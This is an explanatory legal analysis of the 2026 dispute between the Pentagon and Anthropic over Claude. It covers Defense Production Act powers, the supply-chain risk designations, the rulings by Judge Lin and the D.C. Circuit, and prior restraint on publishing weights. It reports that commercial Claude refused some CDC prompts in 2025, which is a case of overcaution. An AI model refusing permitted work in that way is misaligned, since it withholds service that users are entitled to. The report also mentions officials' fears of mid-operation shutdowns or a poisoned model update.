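Under Hegseth's wording, Anthropic would have had no contractual ground to object to lawful uses of Claude in autonomous weapons or mass profiling. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but the department can change its own directive. Agencies can also buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model like Claude could help combine them into profiles of millions of people.

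Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. On Thursday the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Amodei publicly refused the terms the same day, arguing that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. If Parnell and Amodei meant what they said, the two sides disagreed mainly about who would have the final say over Claude's use.

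An earlier dispute of this kind ended without compulsion. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company cancel its contract for Project Maven, in which its software identified objects in drone footage. The lawyer Roland Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that Google probably could not have stopped midway, because standard defence contracts oblige a supplier to keep working while a dispute is unresolved. Google finished the work, declined to seek the follow-on contract, and later won other defence business. The Pentagon could have let Anthropic's contract end in the same way, so a DPA order made sense only if it wanted Claude in particular.

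### The powers in the Defense Production Act

Hegseth did not say publicly which part of the DPA he meant. Rozenshtein infers that it was Title I, which contains the power to compel. The other two surviving titles let the president subsidise production and collect information, among other things.

The first half of Title I's main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), lets the president require that contracts he considers necessary for national defence "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order." If the army has such a contract for bearings that a carmaker has also ordered, the factory must supply the army first. Officials call purchases with this status rated orders, and the Pentagon places them routinely, including for software.

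The same sentence lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of these contracts by anyone he finds capable of carrying them out, but the extent of this power is disputed. The preceding phrase, "for the purpose of assuring such priority", suggests a modest power to stop a company from escaping a priority order by turning the customer away. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, think they can also make a company accept an order for something it does not ordinarily produce. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have needed to state so large a power clearly.

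The broad view has one well-known example. In March 2020 President Trump used the DPA to direct General Motors to accept orders for ventilators, which it had never made. The precedent is weak because the company was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist manufacturer and did not challenge the order in court.

The second half of the provision, on allocation, lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and he may do so "upon such conditions" as he thinks the country's defence requires. The government used this power in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. It has rarely used the power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, so courts have had few chances to decide what "upon such conditions" allows.

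The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition on Title I, under which the president must find that a material is scarce and essential and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market. In the statute, that condition applies when the president uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so an order for one company to supply the Pentagon would probably not trigger it.

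President Biden had already applied the DPA to AI through Title VII, which allows the government to gather information. His October 2023 order made developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, safety tests and handling of model weights. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biden's order helps the government show that the DPA covers AI, but it required companies only to report facts about their models, not to supply them. Title VII also lets the government make voluntary agreements with industry. Trump invoked that power in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together over production bottlenecks, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

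### Grounds for refusing an order

A supplier must normally accept a rated order. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a Commerce Department regulation, it may refuse in five situations, as long as it does not discriminate among customers:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
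- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item itself, unless the buyer is the US government.
- Accepting would violate certain other government orders, such as another Commerce order under the DPA.

All five grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can remove them. Hegseth could have sent Anthropic a rated order himself, but he would have needed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to remove those grounds. Lutnick, a member of the same administration, might well have agreed, but he would have had to make a formal decision, which a court could examine.

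A company that wilfully disobeys a valid order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

If the Pentagon had carried out its threat that Friday, it could have demanded faster service, Claude without the contractual limits, a version of Claude retrained to stop refusing, or a model Anthropic had not released. The law differs a good deal among these demands.

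### Faster service

Claude runs on limited computing power, so customers wait or hit usage limits at busy times. The Pentagon could order Anthropic to answer its requests before anyone else's. The government's case for such an order is simple, because this is what a priority order does and the Pentagon buys other software services with priority orders.

Anthropic's best reply would be that the regulation forbids a supplier to impose worse terms on a rated order than on comparable ordinary orders, but does not require better ones. Anthropic could therefore serve the Pentagon first and still apply its usual usage rules.

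If the government demanded priority over Anthropic's commercial customers, it would almost certainly win, but it would gain almost nothing. The dispute was not about waiting times, and the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks was not in a queue with those customers.

### Claude without the contractual limits

This was Hegseth's actual demand. The government would argue that the two restrictions are terms of sale, not part of the product. Claude has the same weights and abilities whether or not a contract forbids its use in autonomous weapons. The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, and one condition could be that the supplier drops its own restrictions.

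Anthropic would say that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it sells no version of Claude without them. The government would then be ordering a service Anthropic does not perform and rejecting its established terms, and the regulation allows refusal on either ground. The power to compel acceptance of orders would not help the government much if it exists only to make sure priority orders come first. Under Commerce's regulations, officials should use the allocation power only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for defence needs or would badly disrupt the economy, and nobody claimed that Claude was in short supply.

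The government could answer that the supply of unrestricted Claude was zero, which is a kind of shortage. It could also change the regulation, but an agency generally has to follow its own rules until it changes them.

Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself thinks the broad allocation language favors the government. That seems right about the statute, but Commerce's rules weaken the government's position somewhat, so a hurried order that ignored them would have been much easier to challenge than one Lutnick prepared properly.

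Anthropic would also have invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress. Four days before Hegseth's threat, the Supreme Court had struck down Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Only three justices in the majority, Chief Justice John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine, though Rozenshtein writes that the Court did. The other three, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

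Anthropic therefore could not have counted on five votes for the doctrine in a case about military supply. The ruling would still have helped it a little, because six justices had just refused to read a huge power into a few general words. But the tariff statute did not mention tariffs, whereas the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies to supply the government. The DPA is unclear about how much he can change what they supply.

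### A Claude retrained to stop refusing

Removing the contractual limits might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, and Claude would still refuse them whatever the contract allowed. The next step would be to order Anthropic to train a version that doesn't refuse those requests. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon asked for this in February.

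The government's best argument rests on the DPA's definitions. "Services" include work needed to develop a critical technology item, and retraining a model is development work. Anthropic is capable of doing that work, and the government has previously directed General Motors to make something new.

Anthropic would reply that a retrained Claude is a different product and that retraining a model to a customer's orders is a service it does not perform. The regulation lets it refuse on that ground, and Baker's argument about clear statement is stronger here because the government would be directing what a company's engineers create. The order would also be harder to enforce than one for factory goods. Officials can check whether a factory has delivered bearings, but if a retrained Claude still refused one request in fifty, it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had disobeyed or had run into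 the ordinary difficulty of training. Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are protected speech, a question courts have not settled.

The closest cases concern iPhones. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other lawful powers. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California used it to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a phone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple objected that the government was conscripting its engineers to weaken its own product. A day before the hearing, the FBI announced that someone else had offered a way to unlock the phone, and the government soon dropped the case.

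In Brooklyn, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, refused a similar order in a drug case. He held that the government wanted him to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." That phone ran older software that Apple could already bypass, so the government lost even though it wasn't asking Apple to build a new tool. This case also ended before an appeal court could rule, after someone gave investigators the passcode.

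These cases give Anthropic limited support. Two magistrate judges reached opposite results, and neither decision binds another court. The All Writs Act also only fills gaps around powers that courts already have, while the DPA itself grants power to compel production. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have a stronger case than the FBI had, but that judges might still resist making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

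The developer's position looks stronger on this demand. The government would need the broad reading of compelled acceptance and a direction from Commerce overriding the regulation. It would then have to persuade a judge to supervise the training of a model.

### An unreleased model, or its weights

Hegseth met Amodei on the same day that Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely available to its own staff. The public did not yet know the model existed, and the Pentagon might have wanted it if officials there had known about it.

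The Pentagon could have asked for hosted access to the unreleased model. The government would argue that Anthropic could provide access, since its employees already had it, and that national defence has the strongest claim on the best model. Anthropic could point to the regulation's exception for things a company makes only for its own use, which fits almost perfectly because it had not sold the model to anyone. Commerce could override the exception, but Anthropic would then argue that the department was using a power over commerce to reach something that had never been for sale. Anthropic has the better case, although much of its advantage depends on that regulation. It would also lose the exception once it began selling the model, as it did to its Glasswing partners in April. After that, the Pentagon could have placed an ordinary priority order for the restricted version.

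An order for the weights would go much further, because it would let the Pentagon run the model indefinitely and retrain it however it liked, without Anthropic's engineers. The government would rely on the president's power under the DPA to allocate "materials", which the act defines to include products and the technical information that goes with them. The weights are arguably one or the other.

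Anthropic first argues from the DPA's history. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, the 1950 act had a separate title that let the president requisition property, and Congress let that title expire in 1953. If the power to allocate materials already let the president take property outright, Congress would not have needed a requisition title.

That history matters because of *Youngstown*, the 1952 case about Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The requisition title was in force when Truman acted, but he did not use it because his lawyers called its procedures too cumbersome for the emergency. They relied mainly on the president's constitutional powers, and the Court rejected that argument, six to three. Justice Hugo Black noted in his opinion that five years earlier Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

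Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion is the one courts now use most. He thought that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. A priority order for Claude belongs in the strongest category. An order to hand over weights could well belong in the weakest, because Congress once granted the power to requisition property and then let it lapse. The government would reply that letting a power expire is not the same as forbidding it, which would put the order in the uncertain category.

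The government's one other possible source of authority is the Selective Service Act of 1948, the draft law. It still lets the president place compulsory orders for articles that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and take over the plant of an owner who refuses. But Congress wrote it for plants and mines that produce physical goods, so the government would have to persuade a court that model weights are such an article. Even then, the law describes running a plant to fill an order, which is quite different from copying a company's most valuable asset and keeping it.

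The developer's position is strongest here. If the government succeeded, it would owe compensation, and the amount would be disputed separately. The Pentagon could also have lawfully obtained much of what it wanted by agreement. Trope describes guidance the Pentagon published in August 2025 on obtaining the rights it needs to modify and upgrade military AI systems, with or without the developer's help. Those rights come through a negotiated licence, and a judge would probably ask why the Pentagon had not tried to buy one.

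### Renewal in 2026

The power Hegseth threatened to use was due to expire soon. Congress has always given most of the DPA an end date and has renewed the act more than 50 times. In December 2025, it moved the date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Congress renewed the DPA before September 30 through a stopgap spending law, but only for ten weeks and without changing its powers. Trump signed the law on September 2, as the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports. The text printed in the Congressional Record (2026) simply replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026".

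A larger bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could use the title's priority powers only to address a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

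The bill would restrict a future defense secretary less than it seems to. Presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies that remain in force, including one from 2015 about foreign cyberattacks, and an administration could try to tie an order for an AI model to one of them. The changes to Title I that the Congressional Research Service describes also do not settle whether the government can demand a product the company does not make.

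Lawmakers returned to Washington on November 30 with no agreed plan for the December 11 deadline, though another stopgap looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. If Congress misses the date, most of the DPA lapses, as it did for part of autumn 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies cannot then issue new rated contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones. They can arguably still place rated orders under flexible contracts that already carry a rating. A lapse would therefore give more protection to a developer that had never accepted a rated contract than to one that had.

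### A threat without an order

Hegseth's threat mattered even if he was wrong about the DPA. A company that receives an order has to decide within days whether to obey, and if it refuses and a court later upholds the order, its executives may have committed a crime. Bullock thought Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest and asked a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant quickly. The company would still have been supplying the product until the judge acted.

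The government risks far less when it only threatens. If it issues an order and loses in court, every other company learns the limits of its power. A threat leaves those limits untested, so officials can invoke the broadest reading of the power again in the next negotiation. The vagueness that would hurt the government in court helps it there. Baker similarly writes that potential authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation.

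The threat is also more effective against a company that refuses alone. By February 25, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work, according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic therefore could not hope that an industry-wide refusal would make an order impractical. These agreements do not show that the DPA threat persuaded the other companies, since they had reportedly agreed by the day after Hegseth made it.

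Anthropic did not give way. One reason may be that Hegseth had also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which undercut the DPA threat. To carry out both threats, the government would have had to argue that Claude was essential to national defence while also arguing that it was too dangerous to keep. Any judge reviewing a DPA order would have heard about both threats. When the Friday deadline passed, the administration blacklisted the company and did not issue a DPA order.

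## Two rulings on blacklisting a developer that refused

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 2026, before Hegseth's Friday deadline had passed, President Trump announced on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Departments that relied on it, including the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from "any commercial activity" with the company. A firm that sold boots to the army and used Claude to answer customer emails, for example, would have had to give up either Claude or its army business.

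Neither side disputed these facts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin's ruling of August 27. Agencies began obeying the president the day he gave the order. The State Department told its staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury stopped using Claude the following week. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated the sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

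The formal supply-chain risk designations came on March 3, under two statutes. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into suppliers' contracts.

### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global supply chain was exposing military networks to attack. The statute lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from information systems used for national security. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and applies to purchasing across the federal government (Mondaq, *Two Courts, Two Postures*). A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law by petitioning the D.C. Circuit directly (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases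 on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

Anthropic's first requests to the two courts had opposite results. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings and the designation under section 3252. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some harm it could not recover later, since it cannot sue the government for the lost business. But they weighed that "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. They put the case on a fast schedule without deciding whether the designation was lawful.

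So from April, other agencies could use Claude again and the Pentagon could keep excluding it.

### Judge Lin on retaliation

Lin decided the San Francisco case by summary judgment, without a trial, because the facts that mattered were not in dispute. She began with the First Amendment claim. A company alleging retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

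The government argued that Anthropic had been negotiating a contract, and that this was not speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had publicly discussed how far the state should use AI for surveillance and weapons. She also noted that the Supreme Court in *NRA v. Vullo* had refused to treat pressure on business relationships as unrelated to expression. The government did not contest the second part of the test.

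Lin relied first on the officials' own words to assess their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" a day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when it began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

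The government's best answer was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the sanctions came only when his company refused to drop its limits. Hegseth had threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public statement, and had tied it to the contract terms. Lin replied that the same limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and officials praised Claude. Nobody at the department had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the press reported the dispute. She also cited a filing in which the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed, and concluded that accepting the terms would not have protected the company.

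That last point is weak, because Hegseth had told Anthropic that accepting the terms would avoid the designation. Michael's memo is much better evidence, but he listed the contract position together with the public criticism. The memo shows that speech was one reason for the designation, but it is less conclusive about whether the department would have excluded Claude from its own systems if Anthropic had refused without criticising it publicly. The government had hardly any defence for the other two measures, since a ban covering the Treasury's office software or a boot maker's emails does nothing to protect a weapons system.

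When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts give it more room to react to speech and weigh its practical interests against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply because ordering private companies to shun a supplier, unlike ending a contract, is an exercise of sovereign power. She added that the government would have lost under that test too, partly because its conduct contradicted its stated fears. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract, writing "we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

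### Due process and the meaning of "adversary"

The Fifth Amendment applies to damage to a company's reputation only when the government also takes away a legal right. Lin found that Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

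A warning would have made a practical difference because Anthropic could have responded to Michael's main fear, that the company could switch Claude off or change it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department tests every new version before use. By the summer the government had stopped defending that theory and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update.

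Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously" add a harmful function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as describing covert acts. Anthropic had openly stated two limits and refused to remove them, and the government could not explain why stubbornness in negotiations would lead the company to commit sabotage. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin reasoned that many software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and explained itself in public.

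Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one from Michael instead. Michael finished the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

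### What Lin ordered and what she left alone

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive, and ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction against the agencies that had carried out the sanctions. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, noting that it had obeyed her temporary order for five months without identifying any harm.

Anthropic did not win on every claim. It had also argued that the president had no constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using its products, but Lin rejected this because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his authority. A president may well be able to tell agencies which software to use if he has a lawful reason. Lin also ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on one of the claims because they had taken only interim steps.

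The department remained free to pick another AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But courts have long held that the government may not end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on public matters. At oral argument, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

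### The D.C. Circuit on the word "manipulate"

The Washington case was on a fast schedule but took longer than expected. The judges heard argument on May 19, asked for more briefs two days later, and ordered another round after Anthropic filed a second petition in the summer, according to the D.C. Circuit docket. On September 25 they ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

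Section 4713 resembles the older section 3252, but it covers the acts of "any person" instead of "an adversary", and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Anthropic argued that Congress still had in mind threats such as sabotage, malicious code and compromised foreign equipment. Katsas disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. He called this a "certainty" and not merely a risk, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports.

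The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The statute also covers manipulation that would "deny" the use of a product, and the judges thought this could include a developer withholding some of its model's abilities from the government, according to the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24's *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження Claude*.

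Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Both readings have some support. In 2018 Congress chose broader words than the 2010 wording, and judges normally assume that such a change means something. But "any person" describes who can create the risk, not what that person has to do. The new phrase would cover a disgruntled engineer at a friendly company, who is not an adversary in the ordinary sense, while still requiring sabotage or something like it. Courts also usually interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it, which here include "sabotage" and "maliciously".

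The majority's reading is also hard to limit. Taken literally, it means that every major developer manipulates its products, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The statute still requires an agency to find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security. In practice, that finding would distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI or Google more than the definition would, and courts rarely question such findings.

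### Why the majority found no retaliation

Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. He wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, the company builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain things, and that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might restrict functions the military considered necessary and covered by its contract. He described the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly and causing an operation to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

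A retaliation claim fails when the government would have acted the same way without a retaliatory motive. If the restrictions and the unresolved contract gave the Pentagon sufficient reason to exclude Claude, it could have done so without wanting to punish Amodei for his opinions. Anthropic had pointed to Hegseth's attack on its rhetoric, but the majority did not think this proved the claim.

The panel also reviewed a narrower government action than Lin did: only the section 4713 designation, which covers the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for the department. Lin considered that kind of exclusion alongside a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government's lawyers could not defend, and she treated the three as a single campaign. A judge who sees only the exclusion can much more easily attribute it to caution.

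### Where the two rulings really conflict

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Other measures under review | Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None |
| Retaliation | Proved | Not proved |
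| Result | Designation and Hegseth's directive set aside | Pentagon may remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' work for the department |

The two courts do not contradict each other about what a supply-chain risk is. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that section 3252 requires bad intent, or with her finding that Anthropic had none. If Hegseth had used only that older statute, Anthropic would probably have won in Washington too, at least on the definition.

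The judges do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought officials had worked under two restrictions for two years and became alarmed when the company criticised them in public. Katsas and Rao thought the department could not rely on a supplier's product. The difference comes from how the judges weighed the evidence, not from the wording of either statute.

The clearest example is the opacity of AI models. At a July hearing, government lawyers told Lin that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them properly, Fortune (2026) reported. She thought this argument was too broad, because it applies to every developer's model and the department buys those. At the May argument in Washington, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals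 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both took the model's opacity as a reason to leave the judgement to the defense secretary.

Each court's view of the restrictions had some factual support. Lin found that the bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. Katsas emphasised what the company trains into the model. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Neither court had evidence that Claude had failed the Pentagon in an operation.

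### Should a supplier be able to limit military use?

Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, Congress and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, and a company that forbids lawful uses substitutes its executives' judgement for theirs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier that takes on essential work and then reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and also filed the only outside brief supporting the government that appears on the D.C. Circuit docket. More than a dozen groups and individuals filed for Anthropic there, among them former military leaders, 149 former judges and Rozenshtein.

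As an example of the government's concern, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

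Anthropic answered that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to any particular operation. Amodei had told officials before the sanctions that he had no objection to the one in question. The two limits had been in the terms from the beginning, and he defended the one on weapons on grounds of reliability. A manufacturer that knows its product will fail in certain conditions is expected to say so. A supplier also has no veto if the customer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth had told Amodei on February 24 that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

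The government is right that no commander should have to call a software company in the middle of an operation. That is a good reason not to build weapons systems around a product with such terms, and so to replace Claude, but it doesn't justify stopping the boot maker from using it. "Veto" would fit better if Claude had no substitute or if all the leading developers refused the same uses, but several rivals had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

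### How much further than not buying

Both rulings leave the government free to stop buying from a developer whose terms it dislikes. The D.C. Circuit also lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using that developer's model in their work for the Pentagon, even if the developer has been completely open about its limits. The government has conceded, however, that no statute lets it forbid contractors to deal with a developer in their private business.

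The cases in between are much less clear. Section 4713 is not limited to the military, so on the majority's reading a civilian agency could try to designate a developer whose model refuses some of its requests. The health agency whose prompts Claude rejected in 2025 might have met the definition, but it would have struggled to show that national security required more than contacting Anthropic. Designations by several agencies could together come close to the government-wide ban that Lin blocked. A developer would have to challenge each one in the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling binds later panels unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's ruling would still help a company that could show the agencies were punishing it for speech.

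A blacklist makes refusal expensive, so a developer might accept terms it would otherwise reject, but it does not compel the developer to release anything. The cost depends on how much of the developer's business is tied to the government. A start-up with no federal customers could ignore a designation, while Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million and many customers who were defence contractors. Trade groups for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and the government did not dispute that the sanctions would discourage others from speaking.

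### Rehearing and appeal

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The docket showed no ruling on the request by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests. But a rehearing is more likely here because the panel was divided and its reading of "manipulate" could affect every software supplier to the government. A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a rehearing,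 which would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment while they considered the case.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the decision in Washington. Lin's August ruling replaced the temporary order with a final one, so that appeal now matters much less. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too, but nobody appears to have reported that it did. The government normally has 60 days from the entry of judgment to appeal.

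## Stopping the publication of code and model weights

None of the developers in these disputes was trying to publish its weights. A developer that was would seem to have a stronger constitutional argument, because posting a file for anyone to download looks much like publishing a book. Officials would first need legal authority to stop it, and the export rules they used in June mostly don't cover published software. If Congress or the Commerce Department closed that gap, a judge would have to decide whether the First Amendment allows the ban, and would look to earlier disputes over information that someone thought too dangerous to publish.

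### The hydrogen-bomb article

The presumption against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost six to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lawyers now often quote this phrase as the test, although only one other justice joined his opinion.

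In 1979 the government persuaded a judge that it had met that test. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used no classified documents, only public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. But the Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret as soon as it exists, whoever produces it, and lets the government ask a court to stop its disclosure. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he blocked it because it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and because wrongly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war, which could not be undone.

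The injunction lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled. No other court has squarely tested the "born secret" rule (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*), and Warren's decision does not bind other courts.

Model weights would be easier for the government to keep secret than the contents of Morland's article. Nobody can reconstruct weights from public sources, while one letter was enough to give away the idea behind the bomb. An order not to publish would work as long as the developer obeyed it and guarded the file, and no rival trained a comparable model. But the harm would be harder to prove. Everyone in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb did, whereas the damage from a published model depends on who downloads it and whether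 anyone has fixed the software it could attack.

### Encryption programs

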